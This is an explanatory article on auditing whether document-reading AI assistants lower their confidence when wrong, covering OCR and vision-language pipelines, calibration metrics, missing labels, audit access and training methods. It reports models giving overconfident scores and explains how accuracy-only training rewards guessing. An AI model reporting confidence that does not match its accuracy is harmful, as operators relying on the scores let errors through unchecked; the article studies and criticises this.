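# Auditing whether document-reading AI assistants lower their confidence when they are wrong, without ground truth

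## What document-reading assistants do and why auditors lack correct answers

A document-reading assistant is software that takes a document, often a scan or photograph of paper, and a question about it, and returns a text answer. The question may come from a person ("When does this lease end?") or from a program that asks the same thing about every invoice in a batch ("What is the total?"). Many of these systems attach a confidence score to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct. Operators send answers that score above a threshold straight to the database and have a person check the rest. Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the question to a person, because confidence is too low.

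The division of labour works only if the low scores go to the wrong answers. Otherwise, staff miss errors and spend their time checking answers that were fine. An outside auditor would normally check this by comparing the scores with the correct answers, but nobody has those for most documents in daily use.

### From the page to the answer

A PDF exported from a word processor has a text layer, which stores the characters and their positions in a form any program can copy. A scan is a picture of a page and usually has no text layer, so software has to turn the pixels into characters before the text can be copied. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) tested tools on historical documents and found that those that copy embedded text failed completely on true scans.

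The older way to read a document is optical character recognition (OCR). *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes the usual process. One component finds the text on the page, another recognises the characters, and a last step puts the pieces in reading order. A language model then receives the resulting text and the question, and writes the answer without access to the image.

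A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, can answer from a page image without first transcribing it. A vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, a learned projector maps those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model generates an answer from them. The system need not produce any intermediate text, so an auditor may have only the answer to compare with the page. In hybrid systems, which are also common, a layout stage cuts the page into regions, a vision-language model transcribes each region, and ordinary software reassembles the document.

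Long documents need an extra step to select pages, because the model cannot usefully take in all of them. A typical pipeline, described in *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026), encodes each page as text, an image or both. A retriever then scores every page against the question and keeps the best few, and a vision-language model answers from those in a single pass. By default, the pipeline shrinks each page image to about half a million pixels. For an A4 page, that is roughly 600 by 840 pixels, or 72 dots per inch, which makes small print hard for anyone to read.

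Neither route is better on every kind of document. *DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using commercial models from 2024 and 2025. On scanned single-page forms and letters, the vision-language model's direct answer contained the reference answer 88.0% of the time, against 84.1% for OCR followed by a language model. On multi-page documents, the OCR route was slightly ahead, at 51.7% to 49.8%. On handwriting, OCR had a character error rate of 9.9%, against 15.1% for the best-prompted vision-language model. Both did badly on French medical prescriptions, with character error rates of 71% and 66% and no significant difference between them.

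### Where errors enter

Reading errors are often small and plausible. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes a system that changed 26% to 20% in a business plan, and another output that added a zero to a timeout, changing it from 30,000 to 300,000 milliseconds. In a third case, the output gave an item its neighbour's score of 90 instead of the correct 92. Someone who saw only the output would have no reason to doubt any of these numbers.

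Models that generate their transcript can also produce text that is not on the page. Li and colleagues explain that when the image is poor, the model may rely on patterns learned in training. Published evaluations report fabricated text and table rows as well as omissions. Li and colleagues also describe a fault in olmOCR 2, a document-reading model that invented text when given a blank page because a software bug had kept blank pages out of its training data. After the developers fixed the bug and retrained the model, its benchmark scores did not change, so the benchmark would not have revealed the fault.

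Tables are a separate source of errors. *PageRecall* (2026), a system that extracts results from scientific papers, usually extracted the correct row labels, but its cell accuracy was only 0.242. In the cases inspected, the main causes were misread numbers in dense tables and cells whose meaning depends on a multi-level header. Because these were research papers, the figure is weak evidence about accuracy on invoices, though invoices have dense tables too.

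A missing page lowers accuracy more than most reading errors do. *Locating Failure* tested questions that need several pages and removed one of the needed pages. Accuracy fell from 39.2% to 18.5% when the retriever had ranked the removed page lowest, and to 15.9% when it had ranked that page highest. Extra pages reduced accuracy more gradually. With all the needed pages present, adding up to 18 irrelevant ones lowered the main model's accuracy from 54.4% to 43.2%.

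The model can also have the right pages, read them correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the same experiments, the largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 74.4% of single-source questions but 49.9% of those that required combining evidence. *DocScope* (2026), which includes a manual analysis of nearly 200 errors, gives a similar breakdown: failures to find the right page or region, then misread tables and text, then faulty reasoning or arithmetic.

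Errors at one stage carry into the next. *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026) gives the example of a question about the spread of a virus. OCR had merged the relevant story into a block with an unrelated heading, the selection step left the story off its shortlist, and the model solved a problem about potted flowers instead. Because that passage was solvable, a confidence score computed at the last stage could easily have been high. Benkirane and colleagues point out that a benchmark that reports only final accuracy cannot show which stage failed. A single confidence score for the final answer has the same limitation.

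### Where the confidence score comes from

An OCR product may give several confidence scores for one value. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, the documentation for a widely used cloud service, lists separate scores for words, fields, tables, rows and cells. The score for an extracted field does not include the score for reading its characters, so users have to check both, although a version released in November 2024 includes word confidence in field confidence for custom models. An auditor who receives one column headed "confidence" has to ask which of these scores it contains.

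The meaning of the confidence score varies too. Microsoft defines field confidence as an estimated probability, so 0.95 means the value is likely correct 19 times out of 20. LandingAI, a competitor, also returns a number between 0 and 1 but warns customers that it "is not a probability of correctness". If a score is meant as a probability, an auditor can fairly test whether answers scored 0.95 are correct 95% of the time. Otherwise, the auditor can test only whether higher scores go with better answers.

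A vision-language model that answers directly has no separate reading score. Its confidence must come from the probabilities it assigned to the pieces of text it produced (token probability), a number it writes when prompted to rate its confidence (stated confidence), or a further procedure such as repeating the question several times. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) bases abstention on such a score. A function takes the image, the question and the answer and returns a number between 0 and 1, and the system withholds the answer if the number is too low.

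A model can also abstain within its answer, by writing that the document does not contain the information. In *Locating Failure*, instructing the model to do this raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 45.5% to 74.6%, but also raised refusals of answerable ones from 6.2% to 27.7%. A rising refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a system has become better at recognising its errors.

### Measuring the match between confidence and correctness

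Each answer $i$ has a confidence score $s_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers with confidence $p$ are correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, not of a single answer.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bands of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each band $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the band:

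$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfect ECE is zero. The score depends on the choice of confidence bands, and the estimate is statistically biased, so small differences between two reported ECEs mean little.

AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

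$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the score of a correct answer and $s^{-}$ is the score of a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, 1 means perfect separation, and anything below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get higher scores.

Two further quantities describe what happens once an operator sets a threshold $\tau$ and accepts only answers that score at least $\tau$. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

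$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau] \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}$$

An auditor can compute coverage from the scores alone but needs labels for the other three measures, because their formulas contain $y$.

### One log, two very different systems

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them with confidence 0.95 and 200 with confidence 0.60. The operator accepts everything at 0.90 or above and sends the rest to a person.

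If 90% of the high-confidence answers and 60% of the low-confidence answers are correct, the ECE is $0.8 \times |0.90 - 0.95| + 0.2 \times |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.04$. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 10%. The scores implied a 5% error rate in the accepted group, so the system is somewhat overconfident, but many operators could tolerate this.

If accuracy in the high-confidence group is instead 70% and everything else stays the same, the ECE becomes $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$, and 240 wrong answers enter the database rather than the 40 expected from the confidence scores.

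| | 90% accuracy at 0.95 | 70% accuracy at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.95 / at 0.60 | 800 / 200 | 800 / 200 |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 30% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Share of all wrong answers that go to a person | 50% | 25% |

The auditor's log is identical in both cases because it holds only the answers and their scores, and the cases differ only in what was printed on the documents. Any calculation on the log alone therefore gives the same result for the tolerable system and the bad one.

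### Ranking and calibration can fail separately

Replacing every score in the case with 90% accuracy with 0.84, the overall share of correct answers, reduces ECE to zero, because answers with confidence 0.84 are right 84% of the time. But AUROC drops to 0.5, so the scores don't help find the errors even though they are perfectly calibrated. A threshold can only accept all the answers, 16% of which are wrong, or none of them.

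Inflating the original scores without changing their order, so that 0.95 becomes 0.99 and 0.60 becomes 0.90, leaves AUROC at 0.68 because AUROC depends only on order. ECE rises to 0.13, and the operator's threshold of 0.90 now lets through all 1,000 answers, including 160 wrong ones. A threshold of 0.95 would still catch half the errors, but the operator cannot know that without labels.

The Brier score, the mean of $(s_i - y_i)^2$, penalises both distortions. Lower values are better, and it is 0.122 for the original scores, 0.134 for the constant ones and 0.144 for the inflated ones. Like the other metrics, it can't be computed without labels.

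Both failures occur in practice. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters answered 2,000 questions about general photographs with a mean confidence of 0.999, an accuracy of 55.6% and an ECE of 0.443. Every answer fell in the top confidence band, so any threshold an operator might plausibly choose would accept all the errors. The answers were short, and the uniformly high confidence may come partly from how token probabilities behave on short answers. Many document fields also have short answers, so the same problem may occur with invoices.

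The inflation problem also affects product advice. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) reports that a new scoring method for document fields improved AUROC by about 9% for one model and 14% for another. It also tells customers to set a threshold for each field and recalibrate whenever they switch models. Thresholds can need recalibrating even when AUROC improves, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the fields, and the scores themselves can shift between models.

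Auditors benefit from checking which quantity a published figure measures. *The Confidence Paradox* (Tripathi, Nafis and colleagues, 2025) opens with a good example of the problem, an assistant that confidently gives an invoice total although something partly covers the table. The paper defines its "Ethical Confidence Index" the same way as AUROC, where higher is better, yet its results treat lower values as an improvement. Under that definition, a reported "improved" value of 0.132 would mean that wrong answers nearly always received scores at least as high as right ones.

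### The case for reporting calibration as standard

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that every benchmark result should include a calibration score alongside accuracy, because two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one flags its errors. In the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found dozens of benchmark results each but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The GPT-4 report had included a calibration figure, but later releases dropped the practice.

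The paper mainly argues that reporting calibration would take little extra work. Calibration metrics need a confidence score and a judgement of correctness for each item, and most benchmarks already supply both. The paper calls for leaderboards to add a calibration column and for reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in method. The main difficulty it acknowledges is free-form text, where many answers are valid and neither "the answer" nor "correct" has an obvious definition. Much document work avoids this difficulty because a total or a date is either right or wrong.

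I̶t seems hard to object to the proposal as far as it goes, but it would help an auditor less than one might hope.

A calibration score measured on a benchmark applies only to that benchmark's questions. *Edge Reliability Gap* found that no single threshold worked across its two image datasets for either model tested, and a hospital's referral letters differ more from any public dataset than those two datasets differ from each other. An auditor could use a published calibration score as a guide to what to expect, but would still need labels for the hospital's own documents to find out whether it holds there.

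### Why the labels are missing

Confidentiality is the most common obstacle to getting correct answers. Invoices list customers and prices, and medical records identify patients. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies resist giving auditors access to their models because of trade secrets and privacy. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to the documents. An auditor who receives the assistant's answers without the pages cannot label those answers as right or wrong.

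Sometimes even the original document does not show the correct answer. Li and colleagues define OCR as requiring visual evidence in the image for every element of the output. Where a stamp covers a figure or a fax has lost a line, no transcription meets that requirement, and the best available response is to abstain. The right source may also be unavailable. Some reference labels in *PageRecall* pointed to a version of a paper that the developers could not obtain, so a correct finding carried the wrong page number and counted as an error.

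Questions can also be ambiguous. An invoice may show a total before tax, a total after tax and a balance due, and "What is the total?" could refer to any of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class this as irreducible uncertainty, which more training cannot remove. Whether an answer counts as correct can also depend on the scoring rule. Benkirane and colleagues found that models often located the right information but put it in a form that stricter metrics marked as wrong.

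Checking answers by hand also takes time from qualified people. If a careful check takes three minutes, the 1,000 answers in the example take 50 hours, and prescriptions or contracts need a pharmacist or a lawyer. Researchers reduce this work by using a model as the judge. In *Locating Failure*, the judge model agreed with a human on 98.3% of 120 responses, but it was given the reference answer, which an auditor of a live system doesn't have.

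Operators rarely record whether an answer was right. A typical log has the document's identifier, the answer, the confidence score and the time. If the accounts department corrects a wrong total months later, the correction never reaches the log.

### What an auditor may be able to see

How much an auditor can do about this depends on access.

| Access | What the auditor holds | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
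| Answers only | The assistant's text, including refusals | Refusal rates, and the option of asking again or altering the document if the auditor can send queries |
| Answers with scores | A confidence score for each answer | Coverage at any threshold |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each piece of text in the answer | A score the auditor can compute independently of the operator |
| Model weights | The model itself, with its internal activations | Any score on any input, with no provider in between |
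| Operator's review logs | Corrections that staff made | Verdicts on the answers that reached a person |

These roughly match the categories in the wider literature on AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), gray-box access (partial views such as sampling probabilities), white-box access (weights and all activations) and "outside-the-box" access (logs and documentation). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also classes token probabilities as gray-box access. Third parties mostly get black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

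Token probabilities have become hard to get from the leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with the model's reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. On Google's forum, a developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why they had disappeared, and the reply was that the Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intended. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, which documents an interface compatible with OpenAI's, lists the token-probability field as always empty. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* attributes the restrictions to fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

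*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 23% of the reachable model endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities on request. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute these probabilities, but an operator that rents a closed model may not have them to share with an auditor, even if it is willing.

Deeper access to the model does not supply the missing labels either. Goyal and colleagues measured how model access, data and computing power trade off in three audit tasks. Data and computing power mattered more than model access for estimating a classifier's unfairness, but less for detecting manipulated evidence and lies. None of the tasks was about confidence on documents, so these trade-offs may not carry over. Their method also needs known correct values to train and test each auditing tool, and the auditor of a document system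 lacks them.

Of the kinds of access in the table, only review logs include verdicts, and the threshold determines which answers receive one. In the 1,000-question example, staff check the 200 answers with a confidence of 0.60 and find 60% of them correct. Nobody checks the 800 accepted answers, so the staff's result would be the same whether 90% or 70% of those were correct.

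## How assistants are trained to express doubt and how this is measured

The number in a confidence column may be a by-product of generating the answer, a figure the model wrote when asked, or the output of a second model trained on labelled errors. An auditor needs to know which it is, because these scores fail in different ways and training that improves one may not change the others.

### Five ways to compute a confidence score

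Token probability costs almost nothing, because a language model already gives each token (a word, or a fragment of a word or number) a probability as it writes. *Reading Between the Lines*, which compares most of the methods described here, takes the geometric mean of these probabilities. For an answer whose $n$ tokens have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the score is

$$s = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

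Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long, but it also hides a single doubtful digit. Suppose an invoice total takes five tokens, four with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.50. The score is 0.86, although the model gave the whole string a probability of only 0.48. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) avoids this by locating the doubt. It slides a window along GPT-4o's transcription of a scanned page and computes the entropy, which is high where the model spread its probability over many possible tokens.

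A model can assign a token high probability without using the page. *VERDICT* (2026), which presents a system for extracting fields from documents, warns that a vision-language model can give a fluent, confident answer from language patterns alone, without using the image. If most invoices are payable within 30 days, a model can write "30 days" with high probability whether or not it can read the line.

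To get a stated confidence, *Reading Between the Lines* prompts the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 after answering. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full response, asks for a confidence from 0 to 100, and divides it by 100. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether the proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence. P(True) resembles stated confidence, but an auditor can compute it only if the provider returns token probabilities.

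Agreement among repeated samples, often called self-consistency, asks the same question $k$ times with some randomness and compares the results with the original answer $a$:

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{CA}(a, a_i)$$

Character accuracy (CA) measures how closely two strings match, character by character. It is lenient for numbers. If every sample reads 1,234.50 where the answer was 1,284.50, seven of the eight characters match and the score is about 0.88. A model that misreads the page the same way every time gets a perfect score.

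The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt to answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain. The score is 0 if the model uses that phrase and 1 if it doesn't, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

The fifth source is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts whether the answer is right. Each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The best-performing design in *Reading Between the Lines* averages the hidden states $h_j^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$ over the $m$ tokens of the answer,

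$$\bar h^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j^{(\ell)}$$

and trains a separate classifier for each layer on labelled answers. It keeps the five layers whose classifiers did best on validation data and lets them vote. Another design uses attention weights, which measure how strongly each token of the answer drew on each part of the image. For both models tested, the signal on three of the four benchmarks was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the output. That fits the idea that later training distorts the output probabilities more than the internal activity.

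An outsider can get some of these signals much more easily than others.

| Signal | What an outsider needs | Labels needed to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities from the provider, or the model weights | None |
| Stated confidence | A follow-up question after each answer | None |
| Agreement among samples | Several runs of the same question | None |
| "I don't know" instruction | Control over the prompt | None |
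| Probe | Model weights and activations | A training set of labelled answers |

With the leading commercial models, that mostly leaves the three signals in the middle. The auditor also has to obtain them through the operator's own system, because sending the same page to the same underlying model with a different prompt or at a different resolution measures a different assistant. Four of the signals can be computed without labels, but choosing a sensible threshold for them requires labels.

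### The comparison on four text-reading benchmarks

*Reading Between the Lines* tested these methods on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. The benchmarks were OCRBench v2 (10,000 questions on reading text, including documents), SEED-Bench-2-Plus (charts, maps and web pages), HierText (photographed scenes and documents) and EgoTextVQA (video from driving and housework). The study used 60% of each dataset to train the methods that need training, 20% to choose thresholds and layers, and 20% for the final test.

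The main metric is abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the system made the right choice by answering correctly or by abstaining when its answer was wrong. Effective reliability is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly. With $a_i = 1$ if the system answers question $i$ and 0 if it abstains, and $y_i$ as the label (which can be fractional here, for partly correct text),

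$$\mathrm{AA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[a_i y_i + (1-a_i)(1-y_i)\bigr] \qquad \mathrm{ER} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i(2y_i-1)$$

The study also reports accuracy among the answered questions and the share of abstentions that were justified. The first can be very high for a system that almost never answers, and the second for one that almost never abstains.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL, mean AA | Gemma 3, mean AA |
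|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Stated confidence | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| "I don't know" instruction | 0.427 | 0.504 |
| Model fine-tuned as a judge | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Hidden-state probes | 0.750 | 0.727 |

The instruction did badly because the models hardly ever followed it. On all four benchmarks, Qwen's accuracy on the questions it answered equaled its abstention accuracy, as would happen if it had answered every question.

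The paper reports that hidden-state probes improve on the best baselines by 7.6%, but the averages in its results table show a smaller gain. Averaged over both models, the probes score 0.739 and the fine-tuned judge 0.694, a relative gain of about 6%. Against the best baseline for each model, the gain is 2.8 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma.

Subtracting ER from AA gives the average of $1-y_i$, which is the share of answers that were wrong. A system that abstains on every question has an abstention accuracy equal to this share. On OCRBench v2, 0.557 of Qwen's answers were wrong. Stated confidence had an abstention accuracy of 0.592, barely better than abstaining on every question, while the probes reached 0.789.

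That share should be the same for every method, since they should all be judging the same answers, but on two benchmarks it isn't. For Gemma on HierText, it is about 63% for token probability, stated confidence and agreement, and about 56% for the judge and the probes. The study apparently did not score these two groups of methods on the same answers, so comparisons between them are shaky. The judge and the probes do have matching shares, so the narrower result that the probes beat the judge in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset seems solid.

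Probes also did worse on unfamiliar data. After training on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, Qwen's hidden-state probes averaged 0.537 on the other three benchmarks, against 0.680 for agreement among samples. On OCRBench v2 they scored 0.501, below the 0.557 that a system would get by always abstaining. Training on the more varied OCRBench v2 raised the average on the other benchmarks to 0.668. An auditor who trains a probe on public data and applies it to a hospital's letters can't assume it will do as well as it did in the original test.

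### Results on business documents

Those benchmarks mix documents with street signs and charts. Two studies of field extraction are closer to what an invoice-processing system does, and both found that the model's own confidence signals were weak.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) tested extraction from financial documents on three datasets. The model's own confidence and agreement among samples reached AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.74. Agreement took several times as many calls but was no better than a score from a single call, because many of the errors were systematic and recurred unchanged in every sample. Adding signals from OCR, page layout and validation checks raised AUROC to 0.91 to 0.93 on the two collections of real documents and to 0.99 on synthetic invoices with clean templates.

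*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) compared three confidence measures: mean token probability, stated confidence and agreement among five samples. With a threshold of 0.5, nearly every extracted value passed on all three, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.744, about 0.04 higher than token probability, and a combined model with further signals and a calibration step reached 0.926. The paper's explanation is that most extraction errors start with the document. An OCR confidence score measures how legible the characters were, while token probability reflects only how the model processed them afterwards.

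This is useful to an outside auditor who has the page images, since anyone can run a separate OCR engine on them. But the combined models learned how much to weight each signal from labelled extractions, so the auditor can reproduce the signals and still lack the weights needed to turn them into a trustworthy score.

### Stated confidence in vision-language models

Stated confidence is often the only score available from a closed model. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured stated confidence on questions about images, video, facts and mathematics, and found that most models were overconfident. On a difficult multi-subject image test, GPT-4.1 answered 65.0% of questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.321. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image during its reasoning, answered 73.7% correctly, with an ECE of 0.047. These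 models are now old, so the differences between types of training probably matter more than the exact figures.

One of their experiments resembles a comparison of scans with text files. They gave models the same problem once as an image and once as text, such as a graph of a function and its equation. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.431 on images and 0.200 on text. In mathematics alone, the figures were 0.353 and 0.008. The models did better on the text versions, but their stated confidence did not fall enough on the image versions. The exception was o3, with an ECE of 0.037 on images and 0.081 on text. None of the tests used scanned documents, but a similar gap between a scan and a text-layer PDF would not be surprising.

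Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Xuan and colleagues had the model first describe the image and rate its confidence in that description, then answer the question and give a second confidence rating. This lowered the large Qwen model's ECE on images from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. An average gap of 0.365 between confidence and accuracy is still far too large to treat the model's stated confidence as a probability.

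Models with about the same accuracy can also differ in how useful their confidence is. *Cheap When Confident* compared Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B on geometry questions with diagrams. Both answered 67% to 69% correctly, but mean confidence on wrong answers was 0.70 for Claude and 0.94 for Pixtral. Keeping only Claude's most confident 40% of answers raised accuracy to 86%. Pixtral gave 63% of its answers the same top score, so no threshold could separate those answers from one another. The test had only 40 questions, so the exact figures are unreliable. But an auditor can easily check whether a model gives many answers the same score, because this doesn't require labels.

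Studies comparing stated confidence with token probability have reached opposite conclusions about which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can change with how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are the same. An operator who claims to have chosen "the better-calibrated score" therefore needs to state the prompt, the formula and the metric.

### Why accuracy training encourages guessing

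A training scheme that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention makes guessing the best policy. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses $k$ points, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $k/(1+k)$, which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine.

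*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which training reinforces a model's high-scoring answers, hurts calibration. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of stated confidence on medical images, summarises earlier work which found that training models to follow human preferences similarly hurts the calibration of their token probabilities.

One remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of appropriate doubt. R-Tuning adds "I am sure" to correct training answers and "I am unsure" to incorrect ones. In the four-benchmark comparison, its abstention accuracy averaged only 0.628 and 0.539 on the image benchmarks. Other methods base their training targets on how well the model's sampled answers agree, which requires no labels. But the model then learns to report how consistent it is, so if it misread a document the same way each time, it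 would learn to be confident in the error.

### HonestVQA step by step

HonestVQA, proposed by Tripathi and colleagues, is one of the few attempts to train calibrated confidence specifically for questions about documents. It wraps around an existing document model and has three parts.

It first computes two quantities from the model's probabilities over possible answers. Confidence $C$ is the highest probability given to any answer. Entropy $U$ measures how widely the probability is spread.

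The second part is an alignment loss, a penalty that training tries to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y \ne y^{*}]\,C + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat y, y^{*})$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $y^{*}$ is the correct one. The first term penalizes a wrong answer in proportion to the model's confidence in it. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 1.0 and $\beta$ to 0.5.

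The third is a contrastive loss. It represents answers as vectors and pulls the vector for a question and its answer, $h$, towards an acceptable answer $h^{+}$ and away from a misleading one $h^{-}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - \mathrm{sim}(h, h^{+}) + \mathrm{sim}(h, h^{-})\bigr)$$

Here, sim measures similarity, and $m$ is the margin by which the acceptable answer should be closer than the misleading one. Acceptable answers are close in meaning to the correct one. Misleading answers are wrong answers with confidence above 0.8 and entropy below 0.5.

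Tripathi and colleagues applied this to three document models, LayoutLMv3, UDOP and Donut, and tested them on scanned documents (SpDocVQA), receipts (SROIE) and InfographicsVQA. For LayoutLMv3 on the scanned documents, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 75.9%. The Honesty Score fell from 0.185 to 0.113 and the Ethical Confidence Index from 0.210 to 0.132. The paper presents both decreases as improvements.

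Tripathi and colleagues call the method self-supervised, which means training without human labels, but both terms of the alignment loss use the correct answer $y^{*}$, and so does the choice of acceptable and misleading answers. An operator without correct answers could not train with it.

The paper's tables mark lower values as better for both the Honesty Score and the Ethical Confidence Index, its name for AUROC, although higher is better for both. The paper defines the Honesty Score as $H = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,|C - A|$, where $C$ is confidence and $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Taken literally, an "improved" Honesty Score of 0.113 means that confidence was off by 0.887 on average. The tables may instead show one minus each metric. In that case, the average gap between confidence and correctness fell to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87, which would be a good result,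 but the paper gives no such conversion.

Other details in the paper are also inconsistent or unexplained. Training freezes the document model's encoder and updates only a small added component, and the paper does not explain how this makes more answers correct. HonestVQA reaches at most 73.4% accuracy on SROIE in the main results, but the full system reaches 80.2% in the table that tests its components. The stated contrastive margin is 0.3, but the sensitivity analysis reports the headline result at 0.5. It is hard to rely much on the reported gains until someone reproduces them.

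### Why the average gap is a bad target

Even with the direction corrected, the Honesty Score would reward overconfidence. Suppose a model is right on 70% of a group of answers and can't tell which ones. The truthful confidence is 0.70. If it reports the same number $c$ for all of them, the average absolute gap is

$$0.7(1-c) + 0.3c = 0.7 - 0.4c$$

This falls steadily as $c$ rises, so the best score comes from claiming certainty. Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, gives

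$$0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2 = (c-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.7$.

| Reported confidence | Average absolute gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 (truthful) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The same holds at any accuracy $p$. The expected Brier score is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so reporting $p$ is always best. The expected absolute gap is smallest at a confidence of 1 when $p$ is above one half and at 0 when it is below. A metric is a strictly proper scoring rule if only the truthful probability gets the best expected score. The Brier score and the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome are both strictly proper.

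HonestVQA's alignment loss is not proper either, though it errs in the other direction. Take a question with two possible answers, where the model's preferred one is right 70% of the time. With the paper's weights, the expected loss is

$$0.3C - 0.5\bigl[0.7\log C + 0.3\log(1-C)\bigr]$$

and its minimum is at a confidence of about 0.55. Cross-entropy alone would lead to 0.70, and the extra charge for confident errors pulls the optimum below the truth. Some operators might want that caution, but it isn't calibration.

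### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Proper scoring rules can serve directly as training targets. *Just how sure are you?* describes ConfTuner, a method that averages the squared error over every confidence value the model might write, weighted by the model's probability of writing it. Damani et al. instead add a calibration term to the reward in reinforcement learning. If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness, a model that is right with probability $p$ and reports $p$ earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. This grows with $p$, so the model gains nothing from giving a bad answer and accurately reporting zero confidence in it.

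Such training works on benchmarks. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that it reduced the ECE of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098 and also improved their accuracy. Bani-Harouni et al. (2026), in *Rewarding Doubt*, found that their language models' improved calibration carried over to unseen tasks without further training. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compare two ways a text model can express doubt, with a confidence score after the answer or with a marker written during its reasoning. In document reading, a marker has the advantage of showing where the doubt arose.

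### Marking unreliable words in a transcription

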